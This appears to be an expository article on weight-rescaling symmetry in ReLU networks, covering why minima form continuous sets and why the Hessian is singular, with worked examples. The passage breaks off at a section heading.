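# Weight rescaling in ReLU networks: why minima are not isolated, and what normalization, weight decay and small initial weights change

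## ReLU networks, minima and curvature

Weight rescaling is a symmetry of neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), one of the most common building blocks in deep learning. Multiplying all the weights entering a unit by a positive number and dividing all the weights leaving it by the same number does not change the function the network computes. This symmetry fits poorly with the usual picture of training, in which an algorithm moves downhill on a surface until it reaches the bottom of a bowl. It also complicates long-running efforts to use the shape of that bowl to predict how well a trained network will do on new data.

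### The network and its training loss

A feedforward network passes its input, a vector of numbers, through a sequence of layers. In the definition that Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use, each hidden layer takes the vector h that the previous layer produced and returns

σ(Wh + b),

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The output layer does the same without σ. One entry of a hidden layer is a neuron: it forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds its bias and applies σ. In a ReLU network σ(z) = max(z, 0), so a negative sum becomes zero and a positive one passes through untouched. Without some such bend between the layers, the whole stack would collapse into a single matrix multiplication plus a constant.

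The designer chooses the number of layers and neurons beforehand. Training changes only the weights and biases, which it is convenient to collect in one long vector θ and to call "the weights" wherever the distinction does not matter. Given m training examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, the training loss is the average error

L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where f(x; θ) is the network's output and ℓ measures how far an output lies from its target. For squared loss, ℓ is half the squared difference. The examples stay fixed during training, so L is a function of the weights alone. It assigns one number to every point of a space that has as many dimensions as the network has weights. What people want in the end is a low error on examples from outside the training set, and a network that achieves this generalizes well.

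The smallest useful case has one hidden neuron, no bias and a single number as input: f(x) = a·max(wx, 0), with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a. Train it on one example, x = 1 with target 1. As long as w is positive the loss is

L(w, a) = ½(aw − 1)².

Training lowers the loss by moving the weights θ against its gradient ∇L, the vector of its partial derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. With millions of examples, the full gradient takes a lot of computation to evaluate, so most people use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates it from a small random batch at each step. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights move along a smooth curve.

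In the one-neuron network, the derivative of the loss is (aw − 1)a with respect to w and (aw − 1)w with respect to a. At w = 1, a = 0.5, the loss is 0.125 and the gradient is (−0.25, −0.5). One gradient descent step with η = 0.1 gives w = 1.025, a = 0.55, where the loss is about 0.0952.

### Minima

A point θ* is a local minimum if no point in some small ball around it has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere has a lower loss. Where the loss is differentiable, the gradient at a local minimum must be zero, since otherwise a small enough step against the gradient would lower the loss. The gradient is also zero at maxima and at saddle points, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, so a zero gradient does not prove that a point is a local minimum.

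Training is not generally guaranteed to end at a global minimum, and Petersen and Zech warn that it may stop at a worse local minimum or at a saddle. Even the one-neuron network has bad local minima. If w is negative, the neuron outputs zero on the training example and the loss is ½ for every a. All nearby points have the same loss, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never leaves. Petersen and Zech describe the same problem, usually called a dead neuron, in a slightly larger network. The case w > 0 is more interesting.

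A local minimum is isolated if some ball around it contains no other local minimum. It is strict if every other point in some ball around it has a higher loss. Every isolated minimum is strict, but a strict minimum need not be isolated. *Unconstrained Minimization in 1D* (Gleich, 2026) gives the example x⁴(cos(1/x) + 2), set to 0 at x = 0. This function stays between x⁴ and 3x⁴, so zero is a strict minimum, but the cosine oscillates faster and faster near zero and creates infinitely many other local minima arbitrarily close to it.

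### The Hessian and the bowl

To see what the loss does around a point, expand it to second order. For a small displacement δ,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The matrix H is the Hessian. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weights θᵢ and θⱼ. In the one-neuron network, the second derivative with respect to w is a², the one with respect to a is w², and the mixed one is 2aw − 1. At the starting point above (w = 1, a = 0.5), these equal 0.25, 1 and 0. For the step (0.025, 0.05), the expansion predicts a loss of 0.125 − 0.03125 + 0.00133 = 0.09508, and the true value is 0.09516.

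At a minimum the gradient term disappears, leaving the quadratic term. Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. Moving a distance t along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about ½λt². If λ is positive, the loss curves upward in that direction, more steeply for larger λ. If λ is negative, the loss falls, so the point is not a minimum. If λ is zero, the direction is flat to second order, and the higher-order terms left out of the expansion determine how the loss changes.

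Cartis proves two standard facts about functions with continuous second derivatives in *Problems and solutions. Optimality conditions for unconstrained optimization*. At a local minimum, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. If the gradient is zero and all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive (the Hessian is positive definite), the point is a strict local minimum.

A minimum with a positive definite Hessian is also isolated. The second derivatives vary continuously, so the Hessian stays positive definite throughout some small ball around the point. If the ball contained a second minimum, the slope of the loss along the straight line joining the two would be zero at both ends. But positive curvature makes the slope strictly increase along the line, so it cannot be zero at both. Within the ball, the loss is therefore shaped like a bowl, rising in every direction from a single lowest point.

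A Hessian is singular if it has at least one zero eigenvalue. A minimum with a singular Hessian can still be isolated. For example, the functions u² + v⁴ and u² of two variables u and v have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but the first has a single minimum and the second has a whole line of minima. Zero eigenvalues are therefore not enough to prove that a minimum is not isolated, and one has to show that there are other minima arbitrarily close to it. However, a minimum that is not isolated must have a singular Hessian, because a positive definite Hessian would rule out other minima nearby.

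Curvature also governs how gradient descent behaves. Petersen and Zech consider the quadratic loss ½(ζ₁u² + ζ₂v²), where ζ₁ ≥ ζ₂ > 0 are the two curvatures. Each step multiplies u by 1 − ηζ₁ and v by 1 − ηζ₂, so the method converges from every starting point only if the learning rate η is below 2/ζ₁. The direction with the largest curvature therefore limits the learning rate for both. With curvatures 12 and 1, the best learning rate is 2/13, and each step shrinks both coordinates to 11/13 of their size, about 85%. If ζ₂ is zero, the loss is a trough. The factor for v is then 1, so v never changes. Gradient descent reaches the floor of the trough but does not move along it, so where it ends up depends on where it began.

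### Kinks and runaway weights

The ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative, and the training loss usually inherits kinks from it. In the one-neuron network, the loss has a kink at w = 0, where its slope in w jumps from 0 on the negative side to −a on the positive side. Training software assigns the ReLU a derivative of 0 at the kink. *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for fully connected feedforward networks, the resulting generalized gradient equals the ordinary one on every open set where the loss is continuously differentiable. The Hessian is guaranteed to exist only away from the kinks, at weights for which no neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero on a training example, and every statement about Hessians of ReLU networks carries this condition.

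The other limit concerns the choice of loss. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which for two classes becomes the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the network's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. So q is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The loss is 0.31 at q = 1 and about 0.00005 at q = 10, but it never reaches zero. If the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the output from those weights always lowers the loss further. For logistic regression, which is a network with no hidden layer, *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) states that on separable data the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights reach it.

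The weights also diverge in deeper networks. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks without biases under gradient flow. Once the loss drops below a threshold that guarantees correct classification of all the training data, it keeps falling towards zero while the norm of the weights grows without bound. The norm grows very slowly, like the K-th root of log t after training time t in a network with K layers, so the divergence is easy to miss. Because training in this regime does not converge to a minimum, there is no minimum at which to examine the Hessian.

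Squared loss avoids the difficulty whenever the network can fit its targets exactly, because finite weights then bring the loss to zero. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss also avoids it, where λ is now a positive constant that sets the penalty's strength. The total then goes to infinity as the weights do, and a continuous function with that property has at least one global minimum, by a theorem in the University of Washington's *Unconstrained Optimization* lectures. The derivations below therefore use squared loss or a penalized loss.

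### Why people compare minima by curvature

Two trained networks can have nearly the same training loss but perform quite differently on new data. It would be useful to predict which will do better from their minima alone, and the best-known proposal is that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays approximately constant. They argued that at a sharp minimum, a small change in a weight raises the error a lot, so the weights must be specified to many digits. A flat minimum needs fewer digits and therefore takes fewer bits to describe. By the minimum description length principle, which favours the model with the shortest description, it corresponds to a simpler network, which should overfit less. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also used this reasoning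 to build a training algorithm that looks for weights at the centre of a large box within which the network's output barely changes.

Nearly twenty years later, the idea came up again in work on a practical problem. Large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them did worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six image and speech classifiers with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was similar, but test accuracy was lower with large batches in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

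Keskar and colleagues then compared how sharp the solutions were by searching for the highest loss within a small box around each one. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the more natural measure, but a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. For a deep convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image set, the box measure came to about 9 with small batches and 925 with large ones. When the box is small enough, this measure is closely related to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ_max, because at a minimum a step of length ε raises the loss by at most about ½λ_max ε². From here on, "sharpness" means λ_max unless another definition is given. Keskar and colleagues concluded that large batches lead training to sharp minima and that sharp minima generalize less well.

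This explanation of generalization was a conjecture, and Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) soon used the rescaling symmetry to argue against it in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. The bowl and the comparison of curvatures are easiest to interpret if each point near a minimum gives a different function, but often many points give the same one. Networks with many more weights than they need often have high-dimensional sets of global minima, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) attributes much of this to symmetries of the weights. In the one-neuron network, for example, the weights w = 1, a = 1 and the weights w = 2, a = ½ both give the function max(x, 0), and both have loss zero.

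## Which weight rescalings leave the function unchanged

The weights w = 2, a = ½ are a rescaling of w = 1, a = 1 by the factor 2.

### Rescaling one neuron

Rescaling leaves the function unchanged because the ReLU is positively homogeneous, which means that multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so σ(cz) = cσ(z). If z ≥ 0, then cz ≥ 0, and both sides equal cz. If z < 0, then cz < 0, and both sides are zero.

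Now take a hidden neuron anywhere in a network. Let h be the vector of inputs it receives from the previous layer, w its incoming weights, b its bias, and aₖ the weight on its connection to neuron k of the next layer. It contributes aₖσ(w·h + b) to the weighted sum of neuron k. Multiply w and b by c > 0 and divide every aₖ by c. The contribution becomes

(aₖ/c) σ(cw·h + cb)

= (aₖ/c) σ(c(w·h + b))

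= (aₖ/c) c σ(w·h + b)

= aₖ σ(w·h + b).

The second line takes c outside the bracket, the third uses positive homogeneity, and the fourth cancels c. Since h was arbitrary, neuron k gets the same sum as before on every input, so everything after it is also unchanged. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) gave this rule for the weights alone, and *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) states it with the bias included.

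The number c cannot be zero, because that would set the incoming weights to zero, and no division could undo it. Division can undo a negative c, but the homogeneity step fails because σ(−z) is max(−z, 0), not −max(z, 0). With c = −1, the one-neuron network w = 1, a = 1 becomes w = −1, a = −1, and its function changes from max(x, 0) to −max(−x, 0). The output changes from x to zero for positive x, and from zero to x for negative x.

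Here is an example with two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 3·max(2x − 1, 0) + ½·max(−x + 4, 0) + 1.

Rescale the first neuron by 10 and the second by ½:

g(x) = 0.3·max(20x − 10, 0) + 1·max(−½x + 2, 0) + 1.

At x = 2, the hidden neurons output 3 and 2 in f, and 30 and 1 in g. After multiplying by the outgoing weights and adding the output bias, both networks give 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. At x = 0, the first neuron is inactive in both networks and the second contributes 2, so both totals are 3. Each hidden neuron's bias must be scaled by the same factor as its incoming weights. If the first bias had stayed at −1, the first neuron of g would output 39 at x = 2 and the total would be 13.7. The output bias of +1 is added after the hidden neurons, so it stays the same.

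### One factor per neuron or one per layer

Each hidden neuron v can have its own independently chosen factor λ_v > 0, with λ = 1 at the inputs and outputs. The weight from u to v enters v and leaves u, so it is multiplied by λ_v/λ_u. The bias of v is multiplied by λ_v. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule in this form for any feedforward network, layered or not.

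The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that rescalings can reach from it. In the one-neuron network, the orbit of w = 1, a = 1 consists of the points (c, 1/c) with c > 0, which form one branch of the hyperbola aw = 1. This branch extends to infinity in both directions and includes the points w = 1000, a = 0.001 and w = 0.001, a = 1000. All points in an orbit give the same function and therefore the same training loss.

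A coarser version, layerwise rescaling, uses the same factor λ_l for all the neurons in layer l. In a network with K − 1 hidden layers and an output layer, this multiplies the weight matrix of layer l by α_l = λ_l/λ_{l−1}, where λ_0 = λ_K = 1. The product α_1α_2⋯α_K cancels to λ_K/λ_0 = 1. Any K positive factors with product one can arise this way, so K − 1 of them can be chosen freely. In practice, neuron-wise rescaling has many more free factors. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each, which have 2 free factors layerwise and 8,000 neuron-wise.

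Biases in deep networks are easy to get wrong. The bias of layer l must be multiplied by λ_l, which is α_1α_2⋯α_l, the product of all the factors up to and including that layer. By the time the signal reaches layer l, the earlier factors have already enlarged it, and the bias has to keep pace. For example, take a chain of three layers with one neuron each and every weight and bias equal to 1:

f(x) = max(max(x + 1, 0) + 1, 0) + 1.

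At x = 1, the three layers output 2, 3 and 4. If their weights are multiplied by 2, 3 and 1/6, the biases must be multiplied by 2, 6 and 1 to keep the function the same. The layers then output 4, 18 and 18/6 + 1 = 4. If the second bias were multiplied only by its own layer's factor, 3, the final output would be 3.5.

If the factors do not multiply to one, the function changes. In a network without biases, the rescaling multiplies the output by the product of the factors. If that product is positive, a classifier that picks the largest output still makes the same decisions, but its training loss generally changes.

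### What rescaling cannot change

In the one-neuron network, rescaling changes w and a but never the product aw. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, add a bias and write the network as

f(x) = u·ReLU(vx + w),

where u is now the outgoing weight, v the incoming one and w the bias. A rescaling by λ gives u/λ, λv and λw. Both products uv and uw survive, since (u/λ)(λv) = uv and (u/λ)(λw) = uw. If u is positive, it can move inside the ReLU, so that

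f(x) = max(uv·x + uw, 0),

and the two products determine the function completely. Without the sign of u they do not. The settings (u, v, w) = (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0) both have uv = 1 and uw = 0, but they give max(x, 0) and −max(−x, 0), the two different functions from the example with c = −1.

Larger networks have one such product for every path that follows connections from an input, or from the bias of a neuron, to an output. Each product multiplies all the weights along the path, including the bias if the path starts at one. A rescaling multiplies the weight from u to v by λ_v/λ_u, so the λ of every neuron along the path appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. These factors cancel, leaving the product unchanged. The path-lifting map takes the weights to the list of all these products.

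In the two-neuron example, the path products are 6 and −½ from the input, −3 and 2 from the hidden biases, and 1 from the output bias. These products are also enough to calculate the output if we know which neurons are active. The output is the sum of the products for paths that run only through active neurons, with the products for paths that start at the input multiplied by x. At x = 2 both neurons are active, so the output is 12 − 1 − 3 + 2 + 1 = 11, as before.

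Rouchouse and colleagues cite a theorem that the path products and the signs of all the weights together determine the function of any ReLU network. If no connection weight is zero, they also determine the orbit. When two such weight settings have the same path products and signs, the ratios between their corresponding connection weights are positive and multiply to one along every path from input to output. Let λ_v be the product of the ratios along a route from an input to v. This product is the same for every route to v, because any two routes can continue to an output along the same connections, and the product along each full path is one. The ratio on the connection from u to v is therefore λ_v/λ_u. By the same argument, the ratio for any nonzero bias at v is λ_v, so the two settings differ by a rescaling.

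Path products are therefore a natural starting point for defining quantities that rescaling doesn't change. There are too many to list, about 10⁵³ for the image classifier ResNet18 according to Lebeurrier and colleagues, but some summaries of them can be computed quickly. Neyshabur and colleagues compute the sum of the squares of all the path products in a single pass through the network, and use it in a training algorithm whose steps are unaffected by rescaling.

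### Permutations and hidden symmetries

Swapping two neurons of the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order of the terms in the next layer's sums, so the function stays the same. A hidden layer of n neurons has n! orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten neurons. Unlike rescaling, permutation cannot be done gradually, so it produces separate copies of a weight setting, usually far apart.

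For some weight settings, further changes also leave the function unchanged. Grigsby and colleagues call these hidden symmetries. Dead neurons are the simplest source. From the second hidden layer on, a neuron's inputs are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it outputs zero for every network input. Small changes to its incoming weights, or any change to its outgoing weights, then have no effect. The one-neuron network with w < 0 is a weaker case, because its neuron is still active for negative x, where changing a changes the function.

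Grigsby and colleagues describe other mechanisms. If two neurons in consecutive layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect. A later layer may also output zero on the region of inputs where some earlier weights make a difference. Or the earlier layers may map all inputs into a flat, lower-dimensional set on which several different neurons in the next layer give the same output.

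To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, they used the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which small changes of the weights can change the function. Rescaling removes one dimension per hidden neuron, so the functional dimension is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. They drew 5,000 random initializations for each of several small architectures. With four layers, 25%, 48% and 66% of the networks reached this maximum at widths 5, 10 and 15. With six layers, only 1%, 3% and 5% did. The method can underestimate the dimension, so the true shares may be higher, and the experiment did not cover trained networks. Still, hidden symmetries do not appear to be rare in narrow, deep networks.

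Even a single hidden layer can have them, because of the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. It makes max(x + t, 0) − max(−x − t, 0) − t equal to x for every t, so a network of this form can slide both of its hidden biases without changing its function. In this example both neurons switch on at the same point, x = −t. The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports that, once one excludes such coincidences, networks with one hidden layer have no symmetries besides rescaling and permutation. That is too strong. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a counterexample with two inputs, in which

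max(x₁ + x₂ − 2, 0) + max(−x₁ − 1, 0) + max(−x₂ − 1, 0) − 6

and

max(−x₁ − x₂ + 2, 0) + max(x₁ + 1, 0) + max(x₂ + 1, 0) − 10

are the same function. By the identity, their difference is (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) + 4, which is zero. The three neurons switch on along three different lines, and yet all their incoming weights have changed sign, which no rescaling can do. Such cancellations need special weights. Ramakrishnan also proves that, arbitrarily close to any weights of a network with one hidden layer, there are weights for which rescaling and permutation are the only symmetries.

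For deeper networks, the strongest result of this type is in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026). If the input and hidden layers of a fully connected architecture all have width at least two, there is an open set of weights that the function determines up to rescaling and permutation. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not weights. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of weights with continuous hidden symmetries, in networks from which no neuron could be removed. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives examples of networks that have a hidden symmetry even though no pair of consecutive layers does, so checking layers two at a time cannot rule out hidden symmetries.

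Rescaling and permutation leave the function unchanged at every weight setting. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that no other quasianalytic maps do. Quasianalytic maps are a class of very smooth maps that includes everything given by convergent power series. Hidden symmetries do not contradict this result, since each exists only at some weights. Because rescaling works at all weights, the arguments that rely on it do not depend on whether a network also has hidden symmetries.

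### Beyond the plain ReLU

The proof for one neuron uses only the ReLU's positive homogeneity, so it extends to any activation that satisfies σ(cz) = c^p σ(z) for positive c. For such an activation, scaling z by c leaves the function unchanged if the outgoing weights are divided by c^p.

| Activation | Incoming weights and bias times | Outgoing weights times |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | any c > 0 | 1/c |
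| Squared ReLU, max(z, 0)² | any c > 0 | 1/c² |
| None (linear) | any c ≠ 0 | 1/c |
| tanh | −1 only | −1 |
| GELU | no factor except 1 | – |

Leaky ReLU outputs a small multiple of z instead of zero when z is negative, so multiplying z by a positive factor still multiplies the output by the same factor. For squared ReLU, doubling the incoming weights quadruples the neuron's output, so the outgoing weights must be divided by four. A one-neuron network then has the invariant aw² instead of aw.

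Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If z and the outgoing weight are both 1, doubling the incoming weight (so that z becomes 2) and halving the outgoing one changes the output from GELU(1), about 0.841, to GELU(2)/2, about 0.977. For large positive z, GELU(z) is almost equal to z, so the symmetry holds approximately but not exactly.

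Two consecutive linear layers, W₂W₁, allow many more weight changes that preserve the function than ReLU layers do. Zhao and colleagues point out that replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix g, which can mix neurons as well as scale them. The attention layers of a transformer contain such pairs. In standard attention, the score that determines how strongly one position draws on another depends on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and the value and output matrices also act through their product. A transformer with GELU therefore still has continuous symmetries in its attention layers.

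Many current language models use gated units in their feedforward layers. Such a unit multiplies a linear function of its input, p·h, by a gate s(q·h), and passes the result on through an outgoing weight a:

a · (p·h) · s(q·h).

Multiplying p by c and dividing a by c leaves the function unchanged for any s and any nonzero c, including negative values. The gate weights q have their own scaling symmetry only if s is homogeneous, which the common choice s(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is not.

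A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position of an image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. Because the positions share their weights, they must also share their rescaling factor, so there is one free factor per channel. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, still allows this rescaling, because multiplying all the values by c also multiplies the largest by c.

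Skip connections force some factors to be equal. A residual block without normalization, such as h + Vσ(Wh + b), adds its input h back to its output. Each neuron inside the block can still have its own factor, which multiplies its row of W and its entry of b and divides its column of V. But the skip connection carries each entry of h forward with a weight fixed at 1. Rescaling would turn that weight into λ_v/λ_u, so the entry must have the same factor before and after the block. In a chain of blocks, each entry therefore has a single factor throughout. This factor multiplies the weights and biases of every layer that adds to the entry, and divides the weights of every layer that takes the entry as input. If the chain begins at the network's input or ends at its output without a trainable layer in between, the factor is fixed at 1.

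## Why minima form continuous sets and the Hessian is singular

The loss is the same at every point of an orbit, so a minimum on an orbit cannot be isolated. The one-neuron network is small enough that we can work out the shape of its set of minima in full.

### The hyperbola of minima

For w > 0, the loss of the one-neuron network is ½(aw − 1)². With the weights in the order (w, a), its gradient is

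∇L = (aw − 1)(a, w).

Since w is positive, the gradient is zero only where aw = 1. The loss is also zero there, so the minima are exactly the points of the hyperbola branch aw = 1, which is the orbit of w = 1, a = 1. None of them is isolated, because each has other minima arbitrarily close to it. For example, w = 1.001, a = 1/1.001 is a minimum close to w = 1, a = 1.

On the hyperbola, the mixed second derivative 2aw − 1 equals 1, so the Hessian at a minimum is

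H = [[a², 1], [1, w²]],

where each inner bracket is a row. Its determinant is a²w² − 1 = 0 and its diagonal adds up to a² + w², so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + w². The eigenvector for zero is (w, −a), because the first row gives a²w − a = a(aw − 1) = 0 and the second gives w − aw² = w(1 − aw) = 0. This vector is tangent to the hyperbola. The other eigenvector, (a, w), is perpendicular to it. At w = 1, a = 1 the eigenvalues are 0 and 2, and at w = 2, a = ½ they are 0 and 4.25. The second eigenvalue changes along the hyperbola, but the first is always zero.

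The hyperbola bends away from its tangent, so the loss rises along the straight line in the direction (w, −a), but very slowly. From w = 1, a = 1, a step t along (1, −1) leads to w = 1 + t, a = 1 − t. Their product is 1 − t², so the loss is ½t⁴, or 0.00005 at t = 0.1. An equally long step across the hyperbola, to w = 1.1, a = 1.1, gives a loss of 0.022, about 440 times as much.

### Minima in larger networks

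Let θ* be a local minimum of any ReLU network, and choose a hidden neuron with at least one non-zero weight or bias. Let S_c be the map that rescales this neuron by c > 0. This map is linear and invertible, and it does not change the loss of any point. Because θ* is a local minimum, some ball around it contains no point with a lower loss. The image of that ball under S_c therefore contains no point with a lower loss than S_c θ*. The image also contains a ball around S_c θ*, so S_c θ* is a local minimum too. S_c θ* differs from θ* whenever c ≠ 1 and approaches θ* as c approaches 1, so θ* is not isolated.

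The argument uses no derivatives, so it also covers minima that lie on kinks. But it requires the loss to depend on the weights only through the network's function. It fails if the loss includes a penalty on the norm of the weights, because the norm changes along an orbit.

Freezing the outgoing weights also breaks the rescaling symmetry. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) describes ReLU networks with one hidden layer in which only the incoming weights are trained, to match a target network of the same kind. If both networks have n neurons, there are n! isolated global minima, one for each ordering of the neurons. If the trained network has more neurons than the target, the minima form a continuous set again, but for a different reason. The outputs of two neurons with incoming weights αu and (1 − α)u add up to the output of one neuron with incoming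 weights u, for any α between 0 and 1.

Extra neurons can also connect minima in networks that have no rescaling symmetry. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves this for smooth activations, which exclude the ReLU. If a network's only zero-loss minima are isolated points that differ by permutations of the neurons, adding one neuron to each layer connects them into a single continuous set. For instance, if the extra neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function.

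### The gradient and Hessian identities

To see what rescaling implies for derivatives, multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by eᵗ and its outgoing weights by e⁻ᵗ. As t varies, the weights trace out a curve within the orbit. At t = 0 its velocity is a vector v that contains

- the neuron's incoming weights and bias, unchanged,
- its outgoing weights with the opposite sign,
- zero for every other weight in the network.

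This is the rescaling direction of the neuron. In the one-neuron network it is (w, −a), the null vector found above.

The loss is constant along the curve, so its derivative at t = 0 is zero. By the chain rule,

∇L(θ) · v = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the rescaling direction v wherever the loss is differentiable, not only at minima. At w = 1, a = 0.5, the gradient is (−0.25, −0.5) and v is (1, −0.5), so their dot product is −0.25 + 0.25 = 0. This identity is also why gradient flow conserves certain quantities.

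For the Hessian, write v = Dθ, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each of the neuron's incoming weights and its bias, −1 for each outgoing weight and 0 elsewhere. The equation ∇L(θ) · Dθ = 0 holds throughout any region without kinks, so we can differentiate it with respect to every weight. Both factors depend on θ, and the product rule gives

Hv + D∇L = 0.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so Hv = 0 and v is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) derives both identities as special cases of a rule for any differentiable symmetry of the loss.

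Rescaling multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by a positive number, so it cannot turn a nonzero sum into zero. If a minimum is not at a kink, no other point on its orbit is either, and the Hessian is therefore singular along the whole orbit.

### One zero eigenvalue per hidden neuron

A network with N hidden neurons has N rescaling directions. They give N zero eigenvalues if they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Two neurons in the same layer share no weights, so their directions are independent unless one direction is zero. Two neurons in consecutive layers share the weight between them, which appears with a minus sign in the earlier neuron's direction and a plus sign in the later neuron's.

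The N directions v₁, …, v_N are linearly independent if non-zero weights link every hidden neuron, directly or through other neurons, to an input, an output or a neuron with a non-zero bias. To prove this, suppose c₁v₁ + … + c_N v_N = 0. The entry of this sum for the weight from neuron i to neuron j is (cⱼ − cᵢ) times that weight, so cᵢ = cⱼ if the weight is non-zero. For a weight from an input or to an output, the same rule holds with c = 0 at that end. The entry for a bias is cⱼbⱼ, so cⱼ = 0 if the bias is non-zero. Every hidden neuron is therefore linked, through a chain of equal c's, to a point where c is zero, so all the c's are zero.

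Trained networks normally meet this condition, but one can construct exceptions. In a chain with two hidden neurons, no biases and weights 0, 5 and 0, the rescaling directions are (0, −5, 0) and (0, 5, 0). Both neurons have a non-zero weight, but there is only one independent direction.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, checked the count on networks with three hidden layers trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. They found 192 independent rescaling directions in networks with 64 neurons per layer and 384 in networks with 128, which is one per hidden neuron. Rescaling neurons by a factor of e, about 2.7, changed the outputs of the ReLU networks by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The same rescaling changed the outputs by about 0.9 in networks with GELU, which is not positively homogeneous.

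### Away from a minimum

The Hessian can be invertible before training has converged, even though the loss is constant along every orbit, because D∇L can be nonzero. At w = 1, a = 0.5, the Hessian of the one-neuron loss is [[0.25, 0], [0, 1]], which has no zero eigenvalue. Multiplying it by v = (1, −0.5) gives (0.25, −0.5), which equals −D∇L.

The Hessian measures curvature along straight lines, but the orbit is a curve. Rescaling by 1.1 gives w = 1.1, a = 0.4545 and leaves the loss at 0.125. Moving by 0.1v along the straight line gives w = 1.1, a = 0.45 and a loss of 0.1275. The straight line leaves the orbit, and if the gradient is not zero, this changes the loss at second order. At a minimum, the loss changes only at fourth order, as in ½t⁴ above.

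The same identity shows that the norm of Hv is at most ‖∇L‖, since D only changes signs and sets entries to zero. The Hessian therefore has an eigenvalue whose absolute value is at most ‖∇L‖/‖v‖. In practice, training stops near a minimum, so the network's rescaling eigenvalues should be small but not exactly zero.

Some symmetries avoid this complication. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities that stay the same when a constant is added to every output. Kunin and colleagues show that the direction that increases all the output biases equally is a null vector of the Hessian everywhere, because it does not depend on the weights.

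For rescaling, there is a closely related matrix that also keeps its null vectors everywhere. With squared loss and one output, the Hessian splits into two parts:

H = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/m) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the output on example i, and ∇fᵢ and ∇²fᵢ are its gradient and Hessian with respect to the weights. The first part is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second is weighted by the errors, so it is zero when the network fits every target exactly. Rescaling leaves each output unchanged, so ∇fᵢ · v = 0 for every example. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves this for deep ReLU networks. The Gauss–Newton matrix therefore sends v to zero at all weights. At w = 1, a = 0.5 it is [[0.25, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], which has determinant zero. Adding the error part, [[0, −0.5], [−0.5, 0]], makes the full Hessian invertible.

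### What a singular Hessian breaks

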